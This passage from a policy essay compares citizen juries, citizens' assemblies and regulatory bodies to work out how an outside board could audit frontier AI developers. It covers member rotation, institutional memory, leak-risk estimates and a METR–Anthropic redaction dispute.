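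San Francisco already had a partial remedy. Permanent auditors in the city Controller's office ask departments each year about unfinished recommendations and publish the answers. At the request of the 2015–16 jury, they track only recommendations from the three most recent jury terms, according to the San Francisco Controller's Office's *Information on the status of Civil Grand Jury recommendations*. A recommendation that takes five years to carry out can therefore drop off the list before anyone knows whether it was done.

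A later jury found similar faults. The San Francisco Civil Grand Jury's *Continuity Report* (2021) says that 18 of 168 replies (11%) from the previous three years lacked a required timeframe, compared with 37 of 606 (6%) in the 2019 count. The two juries may have counted replies differently, so officials didn't necessarily get worse, but there is no sign that they improved.

Other counties have mostly relied on each jury to do its own checking. The Riverside County Civil Grand Jury (2020) set up a temporary committee that reviewed several years of reports in an online archive. Monterey's jury of 2023–24 reviewed replies from the previous five years. The Mendocino County Civil Grand Jury's *Continuity Report* (2020) acknowledged that no earlier jury there had issued such a report or held officials to the legal requirements for their replies. These committees are useful, but each ends with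 its jury, and the next jury has to decide whether to form another.

Officials' replies are also better evidence of what they promise than of what they do. The Marin County Civil Grand Jury (2023) found that in 54% of replies to the previous year's reports, officials said they had carried out a recommendation or would do so. They promised further study in 32% and rejected the recommendation in 14%. The 54% combines finished work with plans, and further study may or may not lead to action, so someone would have to check a year later to learn what the jury had achieved.

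### Do a year's volunteers know enough?

Some critics think jurors know too little to judge what they investigate. In The Mendocino Voice's *California's civil grand jury is in a hole* (2026), a former juror argued that the gap between jurors' expertise and the procedures they examine is the system's central problem, and that ill-informed reports could drive good people out of understaffed agencies. This is one person's opinion, but the complaint is old. Most of the more than 50 officials and former jurors interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Experts Question Role* in 1986 said that juries often lacked the skills or resources for the work, and that much of what they wrote went unread or unused.

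Adeleye and colleagues, who studied what juries wrote about jails and prisons between 2007 and 2017, reached a more favourable conclusion. They consider the civil grand jury a potentially effective form of oversight that is held back by competing duties, methods that varied from jury to jury, and unclear objectives. A permanent office could at least make the methods consistent by giving every jury the same checklist. Without a shared checklist, a jury may find a jail much improved only because it looked at different things from the jury before it.

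Counting recommendations can also miss some of a jury's influence. *Grand Juries Can Have an Impact*, a Los Angeles Times commentary from the same year, argued that officials behave better because a jury might investigate them, and sometimes fix a problem before the jury finishes its report. Both effects are plausible but leave little evidence, and people who have spent a year on a jury may be inclined to believe in them.

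### Replacing a third of the council at a time

Belgium's small German-speaking region, East Belgium, has its own parliament, which makes laws on subjects such as health and education. In February 2019 the parliament voted unanimously to set up a permanent system of citizen deliberation, according to *Designing a permanent deliberative citizens assembly* (2019). A citizens' council chooses a topic, and an assembly chosen by lottery then studies it, hears experts and makes recommendations to the parliament.

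The original proposal, newDemocracy's *Eupen Model* (2019), planned for a council of 24 and assemblies of 25 to 50. All council members would have sat in an assembly, so they would already know how one works. One full-time secretary would run the lottery, prepare information for each assembly and list experts the assembly could hear.

The first council began work in September 2019, and its 24 members were to leave in stages over 18 months, according to *A New Wave of Deliberative Democracy* (Chwalisz, 2019). Since then, eight of the 24 members have been replaced after each assembly, according to *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025). There were six assemblies in about five years, so at that pace it would take roughly two and a half years to replace everyone.

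Velghe and colleagues, at the Belgian university UCLouvain, have observed the system since it began. One of them, Min Reuchamps, also helps design such bodies, so they may be sympathetic to the system. They report that it took some time for members to rotate properly and that the pandemic made attendance harder. They don't give attendance or drop-out rates, so it is hard to know how many of the 16 experienced members usually attend.

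Parliament struggled to use some of the early recommendations because citizens had asked for things that already partly existed or had written something too vague to turn into law. Organisers then encouraged them to explain their reasons more fully, so that politicians could act on the idea even if the exact wording didn't work.

To follow up on its recommendations, the council now regularly arranges informal meetings with ministers and the chair of the relevant parliamentary committee, although the law only entitled it to written progress updates. Its representatives can also sit in on the committee's meetings. Someone who helped to write a recommendation can join the council and explain it to a minister, whereas San Francisco's jurors had to work out what past recommendations meant from old reports.

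When politicians reject a recommendation, they give their reasons in a final committee report. *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* quotes Stuers, who calls these explanations transparent, detailed and comprehensible, but she works for the programme. It's hard to tell whether the close contact has changed many decisions or mainly made refusals more polite, because Velghe and colleagues don't say what share of the recommendations parliament has carried out.

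The council has lost some of its control over topics. Politicians originally had no say over what assemblies discussed, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model*. After a change in the law, at least one topic has to come from the parliament's leadership. Parliament wanted advice on subjects it was about to deal with, and politicians are more likely to use advice they have asked for. But they could also fill the agenda with safe subjects, and Velghe and colleagues think this risk should be monitored.

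Following up on an assembly's recommendations takes a lot of work. East Belgium's original plan allowed up to three assemblies a year, but staff and council members couldn't keep track of so many recommendations at once. The law now provides for five in each parliamentary term, or about one a year. An AI board with a similar council would have to choose its topics carefully, because a developer might release three major models between assemblies.

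### Who briefs the citizens?

A member of the public who attends an assembly for a few weekends can't easily tell which expert is missing from the list. The secretary who wrote the list may have left someone out for a good reason, or because the expert didn't answer an email, but the omission could still affect the assembly's conclusions. The risk grows as members change and the secretary stays, because the secretary is then the only person who remembers how earlier assemblies chose their experts.

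There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Velghe and colleagues don't report that East Belgium's staff steered an assembly towards a conclusion, but they warn that formal procedures can make citizens think they must stay within fixed boundaries. This can happen even if the staff would welcome a different question.

Civil grand juries in Los Angeles took legal advice from the district attorney and the county counsel, who is the county government's own lawyer, and this led to an open dispute. The 1996–97 jury's report was scathing about both advisers, according to Lindner (1997). The court had already dismissed one juror and fined him $950, largely because he said publicly that prosecutors were using the jury as a rubber stamp. Lindner represented that juror in court, so this is one side's account. Even so, a lawyer who advises a jury on whether it may investigate a department,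 and also defends that department, has an obvious conflict of interest. An AI board should hire its own lawyer instead of relying on a developer's legal team to tell it what it may see.

East Belgium's original design had two useful safeguards. The council was to monitor preparations for each assembly, so people who had been through the process could question the secretary's choices. The region's ombudsperson, an independent official who handles complaints, was also to advise the council. A board could go further by publishing the list of experts in advance and letting citizens call anyone they thought was missing. On disputed questions, it could require citizens to hear from at least two experts who disagree.

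Software could steer citizens as well. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and a leading advocate of citizens' assemblies, proposes worldwide consultations on AI in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, and would use AI models to gather and combine people's views. She concedes that models aren't neutral, and cites an investigation by The Economist that found many of them showed more extreme values than the average person in a survey of 88 countries. She would have people check and replace the models' drafts in later rounds, but those people would still start from text the models had written.

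### What citizens chosen by lot could decide about AI

The most useful proposal for dividing the work is a forum post from August 2026, *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*. It separates four tasks:

- **Values and acceptable risk.** An assembly is well suited to deciding what society wants from AI and how much danger it will accept in return.
- **Diagnosing a technical incident.** Specialists should do this, because it requires speed and expert knowledge, and sharing the details widely could be dangerous.
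- **Responding to an emergency.** Officials have to act quickly, but an assembly could set limits in advance on what they may do.
- **Reviewing what institutions did.** Afterwards, an assembly could judge whether they had kept to those limits and acted fairly.

Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in software. If its developer releases it to everyone at once, attackers may use it before hospitals have repaired their systems. Specialists might estimate that a 30-day delay would let hospitals fix 60% of the serious flaws, and a 90-day delay 85%, while customers with harmless uses for the model would have to wait. An assembly of 50 people could decide which delay was worth the wait without reading the developer's code. It would still need the board's specialists to make the estimates, and it would need to know how uncertain those estimates were, because the longer delay would look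 much less attractive if the true figures were 20% and 25%.

With one assembly a year, citizens couldn't make this decision for every model, but they could set a rule for a type of model, which the board would apply until the next assembly reviewed it. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues more optimistically that randomly selected panels could reconvene quickly enough to match the pace of AI. Panels may well be able to meet that often, but following up on their recommendations takes longer, which is why East Belgium cut the number of its assemblies.

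In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026), a legal scholar makes a more specific proposal. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values a model should follow. Members would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would assess the candidate constitutions and test how models behaved under each. Developers seeking federal contracts would have to train the models they offered on one of the three chosen constitutions.

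This mostly keeps technical questions away from the citizens, who would choose between documents instead of writing them. But experts in government and industry would prepare the briefing, though the government centre would probably vet it, and developers could submit constitutions of their own. After three months of learning about AI partly from the companies, members might find the companies' documents the most sensible. Frazier doesn't stagger the terms, so each new council would depend on the centre to explain why the last one had made its choices. Replacing a third of the members every eight months would help, as long as new members were briefed before they joined.

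Landemore has proposed several roles for citizens. In the Noema essay on everyday people, she wants a constitution for AI to be written through consultations, online discussions and finally a global assembly. No court would enforce it. An earlier article, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023), proposed a global assembly to agree on limits for AI and local assemblies to write policies. Former assembly members would sit on the body that governs the process, much as they do on East Belgium's council. Neither proposal has citizens audit a developer.

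The proposal closest to auditing is *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026). It compares AI companies and governments to hunters who would all rather catch a stag together, but will each chase a hare if they think someone else is about to. To slow down, each side needs to see that the others are slowing down too. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators can check this, but can't reassure a competitor or a foreign government when the developers hire the evaluators and set the thresholds. They therefore propose a citizens' assembly, independent of both companies and governments, as a witness that everyone would find credible.

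A lottery makes it hard for a company to pick friendly judges, because nobody knows in advance who the judges will be. But the citizens would still depend on evaluators to find out what had happened inside a developer. They could vouch that the evaluators had been free to ask questions and that nobody had hidden the evaluators' conclusions, but they couldn't vouch for the tests themselves. A government that distrusted the evaluators would probably still want its own experts to investigate.

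Companies have already asked the public for advice on AI, though on their own terms. Anthropic and a partner organisation collected principles from about 1,000 Americans in 2023 and trained an experimental model on them. Landemore, who advised a similar OpenAI programme, says it never came close to the scale OpenAI could support. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks such efforts by how much power the company gives up. At the lowest level above none, citizens give advice, and the company chooses the question and when to ask it. At a higher level, the citizens' decision applies unless the company vetoes it. Above that, the decision is binding, and at a further level an agreed event starts the process automatically.

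East Belgium doesn't match any one level of this scale, because the law requires regular assemblies but their recommendations aren't binding. That combination might suit AI better than the binding decisions at the higher levels. Ovadya and colleagues warn against binding a company to the decision of a badly informed group. A contract could require an assembly whenever a developer planned to release a model above an agreed level of capability, unless an earlier assembly had already set a rule for that type of model. The developer would then have to give one of California's four replies to each recommendation.

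An assembly would need little secret information to set a level of acceptable risk, so most of its work could be public. Reviewing an incident is harder. To judge OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face, for example, citizens would need to know what the company's staff knew and when, but not how the agents broke in. The secretariat could remove the attack details and give the assembly the rest. Two or three council members, under an oath like the grand jurors', could read the full file with a specialist who hadn't worked on the case and tell the assembly whether the secretariat had left out anything else important.

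## How membership rules affect expertise, memory and confidentiality: the cases compared

A California grand jury can lose nearly all its members at the end of June, while East Belgium's council keeps two-thirds of its members each time its membership changes. The table compares their rules with those of ten other arrangements.

| Body | Who sits | Term | Permanent staff | Who appoints | Who pays | Secrets |
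|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six evaluators | Not public | METR's own | Anthropic chooses METR | METR's donors | Anthropic can redact fixed categories; METR can object publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six evaluators | Four months | Apollo's own | OpenAI chooses Apollo | Not public | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo can explain their effect |
| EU scientific panel | 60 experts | Two years, renewable | The EU's AI Office | European Commission | Public funds | Members have a legal duty of confidentiality |
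| Meta's Oversight Board | About 21 part-time members | Three years, up to nine in total | Its own administration | Members choose, trustees confirm | Meta, through a trust | Meta can edit rulings only to protect privacy |
| Resident examiners | Government specialists | Five years at a bank, ten at a nuclear plant | A permanent agency | The agency | Companies, through compulsory fees | Bank reports stay confidential |
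| PCAOB | Five full-time members, two of them accountants | Five years, up to ten in total | Inspectors | SEC | Listed companies and brokers, through a compulsory fee | Some criticisms stay secret if the firm fixes the faults |
| Nuclear advisory committee | Up to 15 part-time experts | Four years, normally up to twelve in total | Its own office, plus NRC staff | NRC commissioners | NRC | Public letters, some closed sessions |
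| INPO | Its own staff and borrowed engineers | Loans of 18 to 24 months | About 305 people | INPO and its members | Nuclear companies | Reports go to the company and its insurer |
| OPCW | Weapons inspectors | Seven years, with exceptions | Support staff can stay longer | Director-general | Member countries | Three levels of secrecy; duties continue after departure |
| UK ethics committees | At least five, including a lay member | Five years, renewable once | Health Research Authority | Health Research Authority | Public funds; members unpaid | Members delete their papers |
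| California grand juries | 11 to 23 citizens | One year | None of their own | A judge, then a lottery | The county | Lifelong oath |
| East Belgium's council | 24 citizens | 18 months, with a third replaced at a time | One secretary | Drawn from past assemblies | Public funds | Few secrets |

### Expertise on the board or behind it

Few of these bodies rely on their members alone for expertise. The nuclear advisory committee starts from the NRC staff's evaluation, and the PCAOB's non-accountant members have inspectors who know how to read an audit file. Ethics committees consult referees about unfamiliar science, and INPO borrows engineers.

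The number of experts an AI board needs among its members therefore depends on its staff. A board with two or three staff would need specialists in nearly every seat, while one with thirty could give a third of its seats to lay people. Lay members of ethics committees seem to contribute most when they can judge the evidence without a specialist's help. This is an inference from other fields, because nobody has yet run an AI board of either kind.

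Expertise in AI also goes out of date quickly. With a major release about every 110 days, a member who serves three years will see about ten models, and one who serves six years about twenty. Someone who joined straight from a developer would understand the current models very well in her first year. By her fifth, she would mostly know how older models worked, unless she had kept doing technical work elsewhere. That work would be difficult for a full-time member who can't hold another job, as on the PCAOB. Part-time members can continue their own research, but the board has to check who funds it.

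Rules about members' shares and future jobs also miss some conflicts. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. If the sale had gone through, Goodfire's staff could have become OpenAI employees without applying for jobs there. A board could require evaluators to report such an approach immediately and suspend their work on that developer until the talks ended.

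### What remains when people leave

Departures can cluster even when terms are staggered or tenure limits are long. The PCAOB got four new members at once in January 2026, the OPCW lost 21 team leaders in 2023, and many founding members of Meta's board could reach their limit together in 2029.

Permanent staff and usable records seem to help more. Case managers at Meta's board can stay longer than any member, and future members of the nuclear committee can learn from its letters what to check. San Francisco's grand jurors had records too, but no index to them.

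Research on groups in general partly supports the worry about turnover. According to *You Can't Put Old Wine in New Bottles*, researchers in several social sciences have commonly found that replacing members makes a group perform worse. Studies that found the opposite looked particularly at creativity and innovation, where newcomers bring new ideas. An audit board needs both long-serving members and newcomers. Members who remember what a developer promised last year can more easily check whether it kept those promises, while a newcomer may be more likely to think of a failure nobody has tested for.

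People also usually recall less as a group than they would by working alone and pooling their answers. According to *Meta-Analysis of Collaborative Inhibition Moderation by Gender, Membership, Culture, and Memory Monitoring*, this loss disappears when couples or friends recall together, but not when strangers or acquaintances do. One possible reason is "transactive memory", a shared understanding of who knows what, which develops in stable groups and lets each person concentrate on their own subject.

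Board members who meet every few months are probably more like acquaintances than friends, so even long terms may not give them much of this. A secretariat could provide a crude substitute by listing which current and former members worked on each question. The contract could also require former members to answer questions about old cases for a year or two after leaving, much longer than the 45 days that a grand jury foreperson must stay available.

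None of this research tested anything like an audit board. In *Adaptive Team Performance*, an experiment on changing membership, researchers put 165 students into 60 teams and paid each student for two and a half hours, whereas a board member may have to remember why she accepted a piece of evidence three years earlier.

### The arithmetic of rotation

Suppose a board has *n* seats and each member serves one term of *L* years. The board replaces members evenly, and nobody leaves early. It starts with *n* people and adds *n*/*L* new ones each year, so over *T* years about *n*(1 + *T*/*L*) people learn its secrets. For a 12-seat board over ten years, that is 52 people with three-year terms and 32 with six-year terms.

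How long members actually serve matters more than the official limit. Members of English ethics committees can serve for up to ten years but seem to average about five. A 12-seat AI board with that turnover would admit 36 people over ten years, compared with 24 if everyone served the full ten.

Longer terms also leave more members who remember an incident. Two years after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, a 12-member board with three-year terms would still have four members who were serving when it happened, and one with six-year terms would have eight. After three years, the board with three-year terms would have none, and the board with six-year terms would have six.

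It's less clear whether the 20 extra people make a leak more likely. They do if each new member brings a fixed risk, perhaps because a few people are careless or have undisclosed ties to a competitor. If each person has a 0.5% chance of ever leaking, the chance of at least one leak over ten years is about 23% with three-year terms (1 − 0.995^52) and 15% with six-year terms. If the risk depends only on years served, term length makes no difference, because 12 seats over ten years add up to 120 years of service either way.

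Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, developed a more general model of how groups fail to keep secrets. In this model, one leak, deliberate or accidental, is enough to expose the secret, and each person who knows it has a tiny chance of leaking in any period. In the version used in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, the chance of exposure by time *T* is 1 − exp(−∫Φ(*t*) d*t*), where Φ(*t*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*(*t*). Here *p* is one person's chance of leaking per year, and *N*(*t*) is the number of people who know the secret at time *t*. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) amended the original equation so that it also works when *N*(*t*) changes. When *p* is small, the chance of exposure depends almost entirely on how many people know the secret and for how many years.

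This makes it possible to include former board members who still remember what they read. The table gives the chance of at least one leak from a 12-seat board over ten years.

| Assumed risk | Three-year terms | Six-year terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% for each person who ever joins | 23% | 15% |
| 0.1% a year for each serving member, none after leaving | 11% | 11% |
| 0.1% a year, continuing for two years after leaving | 17% | 14% |
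| 0.1% a year, continuing indefinitely | 27% | 20% |

The two-year row probably best fits details of a model's design, which lose much of their value once competitors catch up. Instructions for making a pathogen would stay dangerous for decades, so the last row fits them better.

All these percentages are assumptions, useful only for comparing the rules. Grimes estimated the model's parameters from known scandals, which would be a poor guide to a board because its members would mostly be keeping lawful secrets, and because the data can't include scandals that never came out. The model also treats each leak as independent of the others, but in the KPMG leaks one person drew in another.

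Staff and stored files add to the risk of a leak. Fifteen staff who stayed five years on average would expose the secrets to another 45 people over ten years. Attackers may also be able to steal files without help from anyone inside. METR disclosed that in May 2026, people probing its systems tried to reach internal data through a connection point it had left exposed by mistake. If a board's archive had a 1% chance of a successful break-in each year, the chance over ten years would be almost 10%, however long members' terms were.

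Under these assumptions, three-year terms raise the risk of a leak by at most about eight percentage points compared with six-year terms, but halve the number of members who remember an incident two years later. This favours six-year terms, unless the board is more worried about capture than about forgetting. Making the six-year term non-renewable would at least remove the hope of reappointment, which may have made Italian audit firms more lenient towards their clients.

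### One board or six

If each of the six signatories of the White House Accord had its own 12-member board with three-year terms, the boards would need 24 recruits a year in total, while one shared board would need four. The EU found 60 experts for its scientific panel, so filling 72 seats isn't impossible, but finding another 24 suitable people every year would be hard. Six boards would also compete with developers and evaluators for the same specialists.

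If all six companies share a board and every member can read everything, 52 people still learn each company's secrets over ten years, but each of them could learn the secrets of all six. That would worry the companies and make members very attractive to recruiters.

If the board were divided into panels of four, one for each company, every member would sit on two panels, and each company's secrets would reach about 17 board members over ten years instead of 52. A former OpenAI employee could serve on the panels for Google and Meta. A member who spends three years on the same panel could grow fond of the company, so it might be worth moving members once during their term, even though a few more people would then see each company's secrets.

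Some companies already accept a reviewer that works with their competitors. METR has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A shared board's panels could copy the access controls that METR uses to restrict each model's results to the people testing it. But if each member knows only two companies, the secretariat may be the only part of the board that can compare all six, which would give its staff a lot of influence.

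### Three ways to combine members and staff

The comparison suggests at least three workable designs. Each borrows from bodies in other fields, and nobody has tried any of them on a frontier developer. The sizes are only examples.

| | Experts with a small secretariat | Mixed board with a strong secretariat | Permanent inspectorate under a rotating board |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12 experts, three staff | Eight experts, four lay members, 15 staff | 40 inspectors, 12 board members |
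| Who sees raw evidence | Evaluators, and the experts on each case | Evaluators, the secretariat and a panel of members | Inspectors, and board members in disputes or spot checks |
| Who judges | The experts | The whole board | Inspectors first, then the board in serious cases |
| Who publishes | The board | The secretariat, after the board approves the text | The inspectorate, except for the board's own rulings |
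| Who keeps the files | The developer keeps the evidence, the secretariat a log and the reasons | The secretariat | The inspectorate |
| Closest precedents | Nuclear advisory committee | Meta's Oversight Board, with lay seats like those on ethics committees | PCAOB and bank supervisors |

The expert board would be the quickest to set up and would hold the fewest files. But it would have to rely on evaluators whom the developers might have chosen, while the nuclear committee can rely on the NRC's staff. Its members would also come from a small field in which many people have worked together, so they might overlook the same things. Because the evidence would stay with the developer, the contract would have to require the developer to preserve any version of the model that a later member might need to test again.

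A mixed board with a strong secretariat would be better at following up old promises, and its lay members could insist on a public explanation that ordinary readers can understand. Its failures would probably be harder to notice. Members with other jobs would come to rely on staff summaries, and after a few years they might be approving conclusions the staff had effectively already reached. The archive would also be the most tempting target for attackers in this design, because one office would hold evidence from every developer.

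Permanent inspectors would know the companies best and could notice when several developers had the same problem. They would also have the most opportunity to become too close to the companies. Rotating them between developers every five years or so would reduce this risk but spread secrets more widely. The board above them might also be too inexperienced to notice when an inspector had become lenient. This design would cost the most, and it would need legal powers to work properly, because otherwise the first developer to receive a damaging report could refuse to let the inspectors back in.

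### One redaction under each design

A disagreement from November 2026 shows how the designs would differ in practice. METR had spent about 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power, that might prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this because its understanding had changed several times during the work.

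Readers can't see much of the evidence for this. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic could redact anything in this project, which was separate from its arrangement for embedded evaluators. METR could say only what access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR acknowledged the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

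Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he said revealing what was driving the speedup would be commercially damaging and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a serious argument, but a company could use it to hide almost anything about how it builds its models.

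Suppose METR could ask an outside board to restore two passages. The first ranks the possible bottlenecks by how likely each is to slow Anthropic down, and the second gives figures for how much each research technique has improved training. (The real passages are secret, so these are invented.)

On the expert board, three members read both passages at Anthropic's office. They quickly see that a competitor could use the figures to decide which techniques to try first, while most specialists could guess the ranking. The board restores the ranking, keeps the figures secret and publishes a short letter with its reasons. This might take only two weeks. But the members might agree too readily with Anthropic about the danger of helping competitors, since many people who know enough to judge the question have worked for a developer or depend on one for access. A future member would have only the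 log and the letter to help them apply the same standard.

Under the mixed board, the secretariat looks up earlier rulings, takes statements from METR and Anthropic, and hires a specialist with no connection to either. Two experts and a lay member then read the originals. The experts reach the same view of the two passages as before, but the lay member notices that a reader of the public version can't tell why METR was so unsure about bottlenecks. She persuades the board to add a sentence giving the reason in general terms. The process takes six weeks. The other nine members read only the staff's summary. If the staff had called the figures "a roadmap for competitors" without attributing the phrase to Anthropic, those nine might have been much less willing to question the redactions.

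The inspectorate has an advantage because its staff have seen similar figures at all six companies. One inspector knows that two competitors already use most of the techniques, so publishing the figures would do Anthropic little harm. She can't give this reason without revealing something about the competitors. If she orders publication, Anthropic can appeal to the board, whose members would have to read the competitors' files to check her reasoning. They might have to uphold a decision they couldn't fully explain to Anthropic or the public.

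Any of these boards should also compare the whole public version with the whole private one, because a series of reasonable cuts can still give a misleading impression, which an expert ruling on one disputed paragraph at a time could easily miss. METR has done something similar with the risk report that Anthropic published in August. After reading the public and private versions and other internal data, it concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

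The board could also indicate where its conclusions draw on non-public evidence, as METR tried to do in its updated review of Anthropic's February risk report. If the board did this sentence by sentence, readers would at least know which conclusions they had to take on trust.

### Keeping the staff from running the board

Permanent staff are the best protection against forgetting in nearly all these cases, but they could also become too powerful. The staff of an AI audit board would decide which of its past cases looked relevant, and part-time members would rarely have time to search the archive themselves.

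Term limits for staff would help if they applied to only a few people. The director and whoever sets the board's agenda could serve one term of six or seven years, ending at a different time from the chair's. Archivists and case staff could stay longer but move to a different developer's file every few years. Limiting everyone's term would repeat the OPCW's mistake of losing experienced people faster than it could train replacements.

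Members also need a way to get information that the staff haven't chosen for them. Any three members could have the right to commission outside work from a fixed yearly budget without the director's approval. A budget of $500,000 would pay for roughly one audit a year at the lowest of the four levels that Brundage and colleagues describe. Busy members might never use the right, so the rules could require them to commission at least one piece of work a year.

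Publishing dissents is easier, and Meta's board already includes them in its rulings. A dissent on an AI board might depend on secret evidence, but neither the developer nor the director should be able to remove it as too sensitive. The dissenting member could write a public version, and a specialist from outside the secretariat could check it for the few categories of information that everyone had agreed to protect. If the specialist objected to a passage, the board could still publish the member's name, vote and the subject of the disagreement.
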